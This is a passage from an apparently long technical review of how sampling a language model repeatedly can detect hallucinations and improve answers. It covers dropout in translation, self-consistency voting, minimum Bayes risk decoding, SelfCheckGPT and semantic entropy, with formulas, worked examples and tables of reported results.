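Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, studied hallucinations that occurred naturally in translation, whereas earlier researchers had often provoked them by corrupting the input. Guerreiro and colleagues trained a German-to-English model, used several detectors to pick 3,415 suspicious translations from about 1.3 million sentences, and had professional translators label them. Only 294 were hallucinations, and 60% were correct. The researchers counted a translation as a hallucination only if it was detached from the source text or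 contained erroneous repetition, so a mistranslated name did not qualify. In one example, a complaint about the price of bus and subway tickets in Stockholm became a sentence about a hotel near the train station.

One detector, adapted from Fomicheva and colleagues' method, compared the original translation with ten others produced under dropout. Most hallucinations differed from these other translations, and the detector found a good proportion of the hallucinations. But a detector based on the average log-probability of the original translation's tokens found more, without needing extra translations. It did about as well as a leading quality measure that had access to a human translation.

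The extra translations were more useful for repairing errors. Guerreiro and colleagues generated ten alternatives under dropout for each of 200 translations that the log-probability detector had flagged, then chose the best with an automatic quality score. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the rate of hallucination fell to a third. So in most cases the model could translate the sentence and had produced the hallucination by "bad luck".

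Hallucinations with no connection to the source were the hardest to repair. Guerreiro and colleagues think these probably come from training text. Only 4 of 44 were exact copies of training sentences, but the hallucinations contained long passages that occur often in the training data. A model that has memorised a passage is likely to reproduce it even when a few of the model's units are switched off.

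### Why researchers stopped using separate models

Kuhn and colleagues proposed semantic entropy for large language models in 2023, and they used only one model for practical reasons. They expected an ensemble to perform better, but they call the cost of training several large models separately "often prohibitive". They add that the most advanced models usually "are not available as ensembles" and are too large for efficient approximations to one. They also left out mutual information, the usual measure of disagreement, because it is hard to estimate for very large models. They do not argue that one model's samples contain the same information as an ensemble.

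Dropout would have avoided the need to train several models, but it requires control over the network's units, which companies that sell access through an interface don't normally give their customers. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) was designed for even more restricted, black-box access, as on ChatGPT, so it could compare only the texts a model generated.

The remaining problem was how to make the outputs vary. In the Dutch experiment, Xiao and colleagues used beam search, which always gives the same output for the same network, so all ten translations would have been identical without dropout. Random sampling removes the need for dropout because an unchanged network can produce different tokens each time.

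Fomicheva and colleagues had already found a hint that sampling might be informative. On 400 Estonian sentences, they measured how well the probability of a translation correlated with human ratings. The correlation was 0.482 with beam search, 0.526 with dropout, 0.533 with random sampling and 0.538 with an ensemble of four models. Sampling came close to the ensemble even though the sampled translations were rated much lower, averaging 42 against the ensemble's 61. But this test used the probability of one sampled translation, not the agreement among several.

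Kuhn and colleagues sampled ten answers to each trivia question from the same unchanged language model. The answers varied more when the model was wrong, with an average of 3.9 different meanings, compared with 1.9 when it was right.

### What the citations show

The scores that Kuhn and colleagues used for comparison are the clearest evidence that the newer methods descend from the older ones. One is Fomicheva and colleagues' average similarity over all pairs. Kuhn and colleagues cite the earlier paper and keep its formula, but they replace translations generated under dropout with random samples from one unchanged model, and they measure word overlap differently. Another is a single-model version of the length-corrected entropy that Malinin and Gales computed from ensembles. In both cases, researchers knowingly took an existing score and removed the variation between networks.

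Kuhn and colleagues also say that probabilistic tools for image classifiers inspired their method. Yarin Gal, one of those colleagues, had helped develop Monte Carlo dropout and had worked on the Dutch experiment. The paper on that experiment had already described how the many ways to say the same thing make disagreement hard to measure. Semantic entropy addresses that problem by grouping answers by meaning.

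The evidence of a link between ensembles and SelfCheckGPT, which checks a chatbot's statements against further samples, is weaker. Manakul and colleagues certainly knew about ensembles, since they cite Malinin and Gales, as well as Xiao and Wang, as earlier work on uncertainty in generated text, and Mark Gales co-wrote both SelfCheckGPT and the ensemble study. But they justify their method by arguing that a model's samples should agree about things it has learned and diverge about things it has invented. They do not present the samples as a substitute for separate models.

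Xiao and colleagues generated ten translations and used the one that overlapped most with the other nine as their final output. Self-consistency also generates several outputs and returns the one with the most support, but this similarity alone does not show that the idea came from machine translation.

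## How does voting over one model's samples work, and what does agreement show?

Self-consistency began as a way to get better answers to arithmetic problems, not as a way to detect hallucinations. In early 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google had shown that language models solve more word problems if the prompt includes a few worked examples with the reasoning written out. The model then writes out its own reasoning before answering, and the technique's name is chain-of-thought prompting. They took one answer per question at temperature 0, so one slip in the reasoning could ruin it. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, kept the prompts and replaced the single answer with a vote:

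1. Give the model the worked examples (eight for arithmetic), followed by the question.
2. Sample many outputs, 40 in the main experiments, at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7.
3. Extract the final answer from each output and ignore the reasoning. For arithmetic, this is the first number after "The answer is".
4. Count the answers and return the most common one.

If a₁, …, aₘ are the extracted answers, the method returns the answer a that maximises

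Σ 1(aᵢ = a)

where 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if sample i gave the answer a, and 0 if not.

In one test question, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and then 15 miles before the end. How far did he travel between the stops? At temperature 0, Google's model PaLM subtracted only the first 20 miles and answered 40. One sample calculated 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45, subtracted 20, and also got 25. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that a hard problem usually has several valid ways to reach its one right answer, while faulty reasoning is less likely to reach the same wrong answer twice.

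Voting can also give more weight to outputs that the model assigned a higher probability. With a correction for length, this scored 74.1% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, compared with 74.4% for a plain count. The model gave nearly the same length-corrected probability to all its outputs, so the weights made little difference.

### What the vote gained in 2022

Wang and colleagues tested four language models, including two versions of GPT-3, and averaged their results over ten runs. The table shows the accuracy of the stronger GPT-3 version on GSM8K.

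| Model | One answer at temperature 0 | Vote over 40 samples |
|---|---|---|
| UL2 (20 billion parameters) | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| LaMDA (137 billion) | 17.1% | 27.7% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 60.1% | 78.0% |
| PaLM (540 billion) | 56.5% | 74.4% |

The gains were smaller on some other tasks. PaLM's score on a test of common sense rose from 79.0% to 80.7%. Five or ten samples usually gave most of the improvement.

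Newer models make far fewer errors for a vote to correct. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% on MATH-500, a set of harder maths problems, with one sample. Fifteen samples raised this to 99.6% but used about fifteen times the compute. Loo used a second model to pick the most consistent answer instead of counting votes, so this is not quite a test of the original method.

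### The comparison with ensembles

Wang and colleagues describe their method as a "self-ensemble" of a single model, and report that it did much better than an ensemble of different models. For the mixed ensemble, they took one answer each from LaMDA, PaLM and a weaker version of GPT-3 at temperature 0, and combined the answers by vote. This scored 33.3% on GSM8K, compared with 56.5% for PaLM alone. They attribute the drop to the weaker models lowering the stronger one's performance.

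This was a poor test of ensembles. The members of a deep ensemble are about equally good, but here the weaker GPT-3 model scored only 14.6% alone and LaMDA 17.1%. Self-consistency also used 40 votes from PaLM, while the ensemble used only one from each model.

The results for pairs of models are even less informative. Two models that disagree are always tied, and if a coin toss settles ties, a pair's expected accuracy is the average of its members' accuracies. For LaMDA and PaLM that is (17.1 + 56.5)/2 = 36.8%, and Wang and colleagues measured 36.9%. So the experiment doesn't show how 40 samples from PaLM would compare with several separately trained models as good as PaLM.

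A second comparison used the same model, LaMDA, throughout. Voting over three differently written prompts scored 18.6%, and voting over 40 orderings of the worked examples scored 19.2%, both with one temperature-0 answer per prompt. Voting over 40 lines of reasoning sampled from one prompt scored 27.7%. At least for LaMDA on arithmetic, random sampling produced more useful variety than changing the prompt.

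### From a vote to a warning

The vote also produces an agreement rate, the share of samples that give the most common answer, which can serve as a doubt score. If 30 of 40 samples answer 25, the agreement rate is 75%. Wang and colleagues found that agreement was highly correlated with accuracy on GSM8K. They suggest treating low agreement as a sign of low confidence, which they say gives the model some ability to "know when it doesn't know". Ensembles use disagreement in the same way, but here all the answers come from one network.

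Counting votes works only if answers can match exactly, which longer texts rarely do. Wang and colleagues say the method could in principle extend to open-ended text, given a good measure of whether two answers agree or contradict each other.

### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Voting over samples is a special case of an older rule called minimum Bayes risk decoding, or MBR. Suppose L(y, y′) is the error from choosing the output y′ when the right output is y. MBR chooses the y′ that minimises the expected error,

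Σ p(y) L(y, y′)

where the sum is over all possible outputs y, and p(y) is the model's own probability for each. For text, researchers usually estimate this sum from a set of samples and choose the sample with the lowest average error when compared with the whole set.

Researchers in speech recognition and parsing adopted MBR in the 1990s, and Kumar and Byrne (2004), in *Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation*, applied it to translation. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argued for using it with neural translation models. They found that the most probable translation of a sentence often has so little probability that it is "essentially arbitrary". Even a thousand samples covered only 16% to 58% of the probability on average, depending on the languages. When probability is spread so thinly, it makes more sense to look for a translation that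 resembles many others.

Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *It's MBR All the Way Down*, show that self-consistency is MBR with an error of 0 if two final answers match and 1 if they don't. The expected error of an answer a is then 1 − p(a), so the best choice is the most probable answer. The most common answer among the samples is the natural estimate of it. Xiao and colleagues' method follows the same rule but uses word overlap instead of an exact match, keeping the translation that overlaps most with the other nine. Wang and colleagues mention MBR in a list of earlier decoding methods but do not derive theirs from it.

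Bertsch and colleagues apply the same formula to ensembles. If several models produce outputs, p(y) becomes a mixture, which is the probability of getting y by picking a model at random and then drawing an output from it. Voting over ten samples from one model is therefore the same calculation as voting over one sample from each of ten models, but with a different p. The ten models are better only if their mixture favours the right answer on more questions than the single model does.

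The "risk" in the name is the expected error if the model's probabilities were correct, so a wrong answer can have a low risk. If a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 95% as the capital of Australia, the risk of answering Sydney is 5%, even though Sydney is not the capital.

### When the most common answer is wrong

As the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the model's most probable answer, whether or not that answer is right. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) proved in *Inference Scaling Laws* that voting accuracy on a set of questions converges exponentially fast to the share of questions whose most probable answer is correct. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call this limit the modal ceiling, after the mode, or most common value.

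Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.3, one wrong answer with probability 0.5, and another wrong answer with probability 0.2. With one sample, it is right 30% of the time. With three samples, the right answer wins outright if it appears at least twice, which happens 21.6% of the time. Each answer appears once 18% of the time, and a random choice among them is right in a third of those cases. That adds 6 percentage points, for a total of 27.6%. The table continues the calculation.

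| Samples | Vote returns the right answer | Right answer appears at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 28% | 66% |
| 5 | 26% | 83% |
| 11 | 20% | 98% |
| 21 | 14% | 99.9% |
| 101 | about 1% | almost 100% |

The model almost always produces the right answer at least once in 21 samples, but that answer usually loses the vote. Bay and Yearick call the quantity in the last column "coverage". Coverage is useful only if there is another way to recognise a right answer, such as running the code a model has written.

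If the answer with probability 0.5 is instead right and the one with probability 0.3 is wrong, the vote is almost certain to be right with enough samples. The agreement rate still approaches 50%, and nothing in the samples distinguishes this case from the previous one. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes voting as a "mode amplifier" for this reason, and warns that agreement cannot replace checking against known answers.

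To win the vote, the right answer only needs to be more common than any other single answer. If it has probability 0.3 and seven wrong answers have 0.1 each, a vote over enough samples will almost certainly choose it. Wang and colleagues' hypothesis that errors are scattered matters because it would let voting succeed even when most samples are wrong.

Since a test usually contains questions of both kinds, extra samples can first raise the average accuracy and then lower it. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, observed this with GPT-3.5 on high-school physics questions. Suppose, for example, that each question has two possible answers, and the model gets half the questions right 85% of the time and the other half 40% of the time. Average accuracy is 62.5% with one sample and 64.6% with three, because accuracy on the easier questions rises quickly. With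 more samples, the average falls towards 50%, as the vote slowly settles on the wrong answer to the harder questions.

Voting can also raise average accuracy while lowering the chance of a right answer on most questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples from each of two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions. For Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy rose from 34.2% with one sample to 36.9% with a vote over all 64, but the chance of a right answer fell on 56.6% of the questions. For Llama-3-8B, average accuracy rose from 27.3% to 31.3%, but the chance fell on 65.7% of the questions. Large gains on a minority of questions outweighed the losses on the rest.

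### The ceiling in real samples

Bay and Yearick measured the modal ceiling on samples that other researchers had released. One collection has 10,000 attempts per question by Llama-3-8B on GSM8K. Every question got at least one right answer, but voting accuracy levelled off at 87%. It levelled off at 97% for the larger Llama-3-70B.

The gap was much wider for a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, with 256 samples for each MATH-500 problem. A single sample was right about 27% of the time. Voting raised accuracy to 45%, which barely changed after about 64 samples, while at least one sample was right on 88% of the problems. So on roughly 43% of the problems, the right answer was among the samples but lost the vote.

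The same data support the idea that wrong answers scatter. The model gave the right answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, yet the vote was right on 45%. So on more than half of the problems the vote got right, most samples were wrong but no single wrong answer was more common than the right one.

The scatter was limited, though. Bay and Yearick calculated an effective number of answers, 1/Σp², where each p is one answer's share of the attempts. If ten answers are equally common, this number is 10. In the example with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, it is 2.6. The median for the 256 attempts at a MATH-500 problem was about 13.

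### The effective number of samples

Bay and Yearick describe a second limit, the correlation ceiling, which applies to measuring a model's accuracy but not to choosing an answer. Ten attempts at one question give less information about a model's accuracy on a whole benchmark than single attempts at ten questions, because repeated attempts tend to be right together on an easy question and wrong together on a hard one.

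Let s be the average chance that an attempt is right, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between two attempts at the same question, where 1 means right for a right answer and 0 means wrong. The variance of the number of right answers in n attempts is the sum of n variances of s(1 − s) and n(n − 1) covariances of ρs(1 − s). Dividing by n² gives the variance of the measured accuracy:

s(1 − s) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

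With independent attempts it would be s(1 − s)/n. The correlated attempts are therefore worth only

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.5, ten attempts are worth 1.8 independent ones, and ten thousand are worth 2. Bay and Yearick measured values of ρ from 0.41 to 0.61 for two Llama 3 models on GSM8K and another maths test. Anyone measuring accuracy on such a benchmark should therefore add questions instead of repeating the same ones thousands of times.

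Repeated samples on one question are very nearly independent, so a vote over ten samples does not reduce to a vote between two. The correlation between samples comes from differences in difficulty between questions, and a vote concerns only one question. Bay and Yearick compared five separate sessions on the same MATH-500 problems and found a remaining correlation of about 0.0007 after accounting for difficulty. Samples on one question fail together when the distribution they come from favours a wrong answer.

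A vote over five samples from one model has the same 16% error rate as a vote over Hansen and Salamon's five independent networks if the model has a 30% chance of error on every question. If the model is instead always wrong on 30% of the questions and always right on the others, the vote is still wrong 30% of the time, and all the samples agree on every question.

### Do wrong answers really scatter?

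Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, directly tested the assumption behind the vote. The Qwen3 models can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning, using the same weights. Althoubi took eight samples per question in each mode, from two model sizes on five benchmarks, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question were identical.

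On MATH-500, wrong answers from the smaller model matched each other 38% of the time without reasoning and 51% with it. On a science test with four options, they matched 65% of the time without reasoning and 77% with it. Errors spread evenly over the three wrong options would have matched only 33% of the time. Reasoning increased the match rate in all ten comparisons. Because the model makes fewer errors when it reasons, Althoubi also compared the two modes on only the questions that both got wrong at least twice. The increase remained in all nine comparisons that had enough questions.

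This did not make voting less useful overall, because reasoning also reduced the number of questions a vote could get wrong. The share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples instead of using one cut the error rate by about a quarter, whether or not the models reasoned.

The rise in matching wrong answers is a bigger problem for detecting errors. When a reasoning model makes a mistake, its samples are more likely to repeat it, so the agreement rate is less useful for spotting it. An agreement cut-off chosen with reasoning switched off may miss a larger share of the remaining errors once reasoning is switched on, even though the weights have not changed.

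## How do sampling-based checks score a possible hallucination?

Longer texts rarely match word for word, so two methods from 2023 compare the meaning of samples instead of counting identical answers. SelfCheckGPT checks each sentence of a text against other texts sampled from the same prompt. Semantic entropy groups answers to a question by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups.

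### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul and colleagues start from the idea that a model's samples agree about things it has learned. Lionel Messi appears often in training text, so nearly every sample will call him a footballer. For "John Smith is a", the model spreads its probability over many professions, and the samples will name different ones. The method has four steps:

1. Generate a main response at temperature 0. This is the text to check.
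2. Sample 20 more responses to the same prompt at temperature 1.
3. Compare each sentence of the main response with each of the 20 samples.
4. Average the results into a score for the sentence, where 0 means that the samples support it and 1 means that it is probably a hallucination.

Manakul and colleagues tried five ways of making the comparison in step 3:

- BERTScore measures the similarity of two sentences from a language model's internal representations of their words. The method finds the most similar sentence in each sample, averages these similarities and subtracts the average from 1.
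- In the question-answering version, one model writes multiple-choice questions about the sentence. Another answers them after reading the main response and again after reading each sample, and the score rises with the number of answers that differ.
- The word-count version works out how often each word occurs in all the responses together and scores the sentence by its rarest word. This score has no upper limit.
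- The entailment version uses a small model trained to judge whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither.
- The prompting version asks a large language model whether a sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "No" as 1 and anything else as 0.5.

In the entailment version, the small model produces a raw score z_e for entailment and z_c for contradiction. The method converts these into a probability of contradiction between sentence rᵢ and sample Sⁿ:

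P(contradict | rᵢ, Sⁿ) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_c))

The sentence's score is the average over the N samples:

score(i) = (1/N) Σ P(contradict | rᵢ, Sⁿ)

Suppose a sentence gives a birth year. If this probability is 0.9 for 15 of the 20 samples and 0.1 for the other five, the score is (15 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.1)/20 = 0.70.

Many samples will not mention the birth year. The formula ignores the "neither" category, so it still counts these samples as partly supporting and partly contradicting the sentence. In the prompting version, the natural reply for such a sample is "No", the same as for a contradiction, because the sample does not support the sentence. A true detail that the model seldom includes can therefore look like a hallucination.

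### The test on 238 biographies

Manakul and colleagues chose 238 subjects, mostly people, from the longest fifth of a set of Wikipedia articles, to avoid very obscure subjects. GPT-3 wrote a Wikipedia-style passage about each, and human annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences. They judged 40% to have major inaccuracies, 33% to have minor ones, and 27% to be accurate. Two annotators labelled 201 of the sentences, and the harsher label was kept when they disagreed.

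The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, on a scale from 0 to 100. For detecting false sentences, precision is the share of flagged sentences that are false, and recall is the share of false sentences that are flagged. The area averages precision over all levels of recall. Random guessing scores 73 for false sentences because 73% of the sentences are false. The last column shows how strongly passages' average scores correlate with their average human labels.

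| Method | False sentences | Accurate sentences | Correlation over passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 73.0 | 27.0 | – |
| GPT-3's token probabilities, average | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.57 |
| GPT-3's token probabilities, least likely token | 87.5 | 50.5 | 0.58 |
| SelfCheckGPT with BERTScore | 82.0 | 44.2 | 0.58 |
| SelfCheckGPT with question answering | 84.3 | 48.1 | 0.61 |
| SelfCheckGPT with rarest word | 85.6 | 58.5 | 0.65 |
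| SelfCheckGPT with entailment | 92.5 | 66.1 | 0.74 |
| SelfCheckGPT with prompting | 93.4 | 67.1 | 0.78 |

The entailment and prompting versions were clearly better at finding false sentences than GPT-3's own token probabilities. The other three versions did worse than the probability of the least likely token. All five used the same samples, so the gain depended on comparing the texts well.

Finding false sentences is easy when a passage is invented from start to finish. Manakul and colleagues also ran a harder test that excluded such passages and looked only for major inaccuracies in the rest. Random guessing scored 29.7, the best token-probability measure 38.9, entailment 45.2 and prompting 53.2. These figures are more relevant to ordinary use, where a few false sentences appear among true ones.

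When Manakul and colleagues replaced the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, prompting worked better still, scoring 65.3 on the harder task. Sampling is therefore most useful when no reference is available.

Prompting also takes many queries, about 160 to check an average passage of eight sentences against 20 samples. Using fewer samples reduces accuracy only slightly. With four samples, the correlation over passages was still 0.76 when ChatGPT, a newer model, compared the texts, and 0.73 when GPT-3 compared them itself.

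### Semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy for short answers to questions, and Farquhar and colleagues later refined it. The procedure is as follows:

1. Sample several answers to the question, usually ten.
2. Put the first answer in a group of its own. Compare each later answer with the first member of each existing group. If the two entail each other, the new answer joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one.
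3. Estimate the probability p(c) of each group c.
4. Calculate the entropy, SE = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c).

One text entails another if it logically implies it. Entailment must hold in both directions because "She was born in Paris" implies "She was born in France", but not the reverse. The comparison also includes the question, since "Paris" alone is not a claim that another sentence could imply.

There are two ways to do step 3. The first, which requires the model's token probabilities, is to add up the probabilities of the answers in each group. In Kuhn and colleagues' example, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 1.36 bits if all three count as different answers, but 0.47 bits if the first two are grouped together. Farquhar and colleagues correct the probabilities for length and then divide each group's total by the sum over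 all groups, because the corrected probabilities can add up to more than 1.

With black-box access, one uses the share of samples in each group instead. Suppose ten answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1. Then

SE = −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.442 + 0.521 + 0.332 ≈ 1.30 bits.

If all ten answers agree, the semantic entropy is 0. If only six agree, the agreement rate from self-consistency is 60%, however the other four are divided. Semantic entropy would be 0.97 bits if those four all agreed with each other and 1.77 bits if they were all different.

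Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT, a family of freely available models. With the largest they tested, which had 30 billion parameters, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on the trivia questions of TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, where the questions are about a given passage. Simply counting the groups reached 0.79 and 0.66. On trivia, the method worked best at a temperature of 0.5. Raising the temperature made the answers more varied but less accurate.

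### Results across 30 combinations of model and task

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They took 400 test questions from each of five question sets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google queries and school arithmetic. They withheld the passages that normally come with some of these questions and contain the answers, because the models would otherwise have made too few errors to study.

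For each question, the model gave one answer at a temperature of 0.1 and ten more at a temperature of 1. The ten answers determined the semantic entropy, and GPT-4 judged whether the first answer matched the reference. The AUROC therefore measures how well the spread of the ten answers predicted an error in the first answer.

Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with three other scores:

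- Naive entropy treats every differently worded sentence as a different answer. It scored 0.691.
- P(True) shows the model its sampled answers and asks whether the proposed answer is true, after up to 20 examples with known results. It scored 0.698.
- Embedding regression is a classifier that predicts from the model's internal state whether its answer is right. It scored 0.687, and did worse when the training questions came from a different dataset.

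The version that uses only counts performed about as well as the one that uses token probabilities. AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

These values count every wrong answer, including some that semantic entropy was not designed to detect. Farquhar and colleagues do not class as confabulations misconceptions learned from training text, falsehoods that training rewarded, or systematic failures of reasoning or generalisation. In all these cases a model can repeat the same wrong answer, which gives an entropy of 0. They therefore regard 0.790 as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations.

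They also infer that confabulations are a major part of all errors, because a score aimed only at confabulations did better than embedding regression, which can in principle learn to detect any kind of error. This inference is weak, since their simple classifier may have missed information that a better one would have found.

Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, repeated much of this test with three models and four of the five question sets, after correcting bugs in the code that generated the data. With only five samples per question, the count-based version had an average AUROC of about 0.77, close to the original result. Individual results ranged from 0.69 for trivia to 0.87 for arithmetic, both with the same model.

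Semantic entropy's advantage over other methods was much smaller for one newer and larger model. Ciosek and colleagues' version of semantic entropy beat the better of P(True) and the probability of the answer by 0.15 to 0.24 with Llama 2 7B, but by only 0.02 to 0.05 with a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model released in 2025. Farquhar and colleagues had already noticed that P(True) seemed to improve with model size and might become more competitive. All these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so we can't tell from these results how large the advantage is for the best current models.

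### Checking a paragraph with semantic entropy

Two sampled biographies may agree about a person's birth and disagree about her education, so grouping whole texts makes little sense. Resampling each sentence doesn't solve the problem because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, one new sentence may be about the person's family and the next about her profession. This variation reflects the model's uncertainty about the order of the facts and doesn't show whether it is uncertain about the facts themselves.

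Their solution is to turn the paragraph back into short questions:

1. A language model splits the paragraph into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions to which the claim could be the answer.
3. The original model answers each question three times.
4. The method computes the semantic entropy of the three answers together with the original claim.
5. The average over the six questions is the claim's score.

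With four answers per question, the entropy cannot exceed 2 bits. GPT-4 often declined to answer, so if more than half the answers contained a word such as "unknown", Farquhar and colleagues treated the entropy as maximal. They also loosened the grouping rule for these very short answers, counting two as equivalent if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other.

The test used biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. The biographies contained 150 claims, 45 of them false. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than both an adapted form of P(True) and asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. But once the system had rejected the most doubtful 20% of claims, P(True) gave slightly higher accuracy on the rest.

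This test is small, and the procedure requires 18 new answers for each claim, or about 130 for an average biography. Farquhar and colleagues say the main source of errors is the question-writing step, because some questions missed obvious aspects of the claim. The method's advantage over SelfCheckGPT is that a true detail does not look suspicious just because other samples leave it out, since the model has to answer a question about that detail each time.

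### Measuring similarity without strict groups

Two answers can partly overlap in meaning. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) gives the example of "Olympia" and "Greece" as answers to the question "What city was Zeus the patron god of?" Semantic entropy must put these answers either in the same group or in separate ones. Lin and colleagues instead treat the m sampled answers as points in a network and give each pair a similarity between 0 and 1, calculated by averaging the probability that the first answer entails the second and the probability that the second entails the first.

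Their simplest doubt score is 1 minus the average similarity over all m² pairs, including each answer paired with itself. If the similarity in the 6-3-1 example is 1 within a group and 0 between groups, then 36 + 9 + 1 = 46 of the 100 pairs have a similarity of 1, and the score is 1 − 0.46 = 0.54.

A second score is a continuous count of the number of meanings. Let W be the table of similarities, and let D be a table with each answer's total similarity on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The score uses the eigenvalues λₖ of the matrix L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2), where I is the identity matrix:

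U = Σ max(0, 1 − λₖ)

When the groups are completely separate, L has one eigenvalue of 0 for each group. In the 6-3-1 example, the other eigenvalues are 1 and add nothing to U, so U is exactly 3. Partial similarities give values between whole numbers. For one trivia question about a rock band, U was slightly above 2.

Lin and colleagues also point out that semantic entropy scores the question as a whole, so every sampled answer gets the same score. An answer's own average similarity to the samples gives a separate confidence for each answer. In the example, that is 0.6 for an answer in the largest group and 0.1 for the one that stands alone. These separate confidences generally predicted whether an answer was correct better than a score for the whole question did.

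An early LLaMA model answered about 62% of TriviaQA questions correctly. When it answered only the half with the lowest uncertainty scores, its accuracy rose to around 90%. Lin and colleagues also averaged accuracy over all possible shares of questions answered. On this measure, the simple similarity score reached 85.3% and semantic entropy 79.2%, while a perfect ranking would have reached 87.0%. With LLaMA 2, semantic entropy was slightly ahead, at 94.0% against 93.1%. Which network-based formula they used mattered less than how they measured similarity.

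Measuring uncertainty by whether sampled answers entail one another worked better than checking whether they contradict one another. Asked why the plague of Athens was so devastating, a model gave answers that included "There's no cure", "a large flock of birds" and "because they were". These hardly contradict one another, so the contradiction score indicated low uncertainty, even though most of the answers were useless. They also don't entail one another, so the entailment score correctly indicated high uncertainty.

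### Answers that never appear in ten samples

Ten samples can miss answers that a model sometimes gives. If the ten fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1, there may well be a fourth answer that the model gives 5% of the time. Entropy calculated from the counts treats such answers as having zero probability, so it tends to be too low.

Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from a limited number of sightings. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, adapt the ecologists' methods. If f₁ is the number of groups with only one answer, then

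C = 1 − f₁/n

estimates how much of the model's distribution the n samples cover. Many answers that occur only once suggest that many others remain unseen. In the 6-3-1 example, C is 0.9. The estimated number of meanings is the observed number divided by C, or about 3.3.

The coverage also gives a corrected entropy:

H = −Σ C p log₂(C p) / (1 − (1 − C p)ⁿ)

Multiplying each group's share p by C leaves some probability for answers that did not appear. The denominator is the chance that an answer with probability C p appears at least once in n samples. Dividing by it gives rare answers more weight, to make up for similarly rare answers that the sample missed. For groups of 6, 3 and 1 answers, the correction raises the entropy from 1.30 to about 1.53 bits.

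McCabe and colleagues improved this by combining the estimated number of meanings with Lin and colleagues' continuous count. They checked the result against the entropy of 100 samples, which approximates the true value. On biomedical questions with a Mistral model, the correction reduced the mean squared error of a ten-sample estimate from 2.04 to 0.73, using natural logarithms. It helped in all 20 combinations of model and dataset.

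However, a more accurate estimate of entropy was not necessarily the best error detector. When McCabe and colleagues ranked the methods by how well they identified wrong answers, two estimates of the number of meanings, their own and Lin and colleagues', outranked every version of semantic entropy. The models tested had at most 12 billion parameters, so the ranking may not hold for larger ones.

### Reducing the cost

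Sampling ten answers costs roughly ten times as much computation as generating one. One way to save is to get more information from each sample. With two samples, entropy based on counts can only be 0 bits or 1 bit, so many questions get the same score. Ciosek and colleagues instead start with a range of plausible distributions over meanings and narrow it down with each sample, following Bayes' rule. They use three kinds of evidence:

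- how often each meaning has appeared
- the probabilities of the exact sentences sampled, since a meaning must be at least as probable as the sentences already seen that express it
- how many meanings questions of the same kind usually have, which they estimate from 200 training questions

Their score is the average entropy over the distributions that remain plausible. It works even with one sample. For example, if the model gave the sampled sentence a probability close to 1, the entropy must be close to 0.

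With Llama 2 on TriviaQA, the method reached an AUROC of 0.737 from two samples, compared with 0.670 for counts. With five samples, the figures were 0.763 and 0.734. The method can also stop sampling once its estimate is precise enough, so easy questions use fewer samples. Ciosek and colleagues report that it matches the original method with 59% of the samples, while the abstract of another version of *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* gives 53%. The method needs token probabilities, so it does not work with black-box access.

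Another way to save computation is to reuse results when several answers begin with the same words. Answers to "What is the capital of Brazil?", for example, may begin "The capital of Brazil is". A model's probabilities for the next token depend only on the text so far, so those for a shared opening can be calculated once, stored and reused without changing the output. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Memories*, found that with Llama 2 7B, more than 70% of pairs of responses began with the same words, and these shared openings made up more than 25% of all words.

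Gao and colleagues save more by lowering the temperature for words that seem unimportant to the answer, so that more openings match. The samples then no longer come from the model's original distribution. They report that the combined method is up to three times faster with no loss of AUROC.

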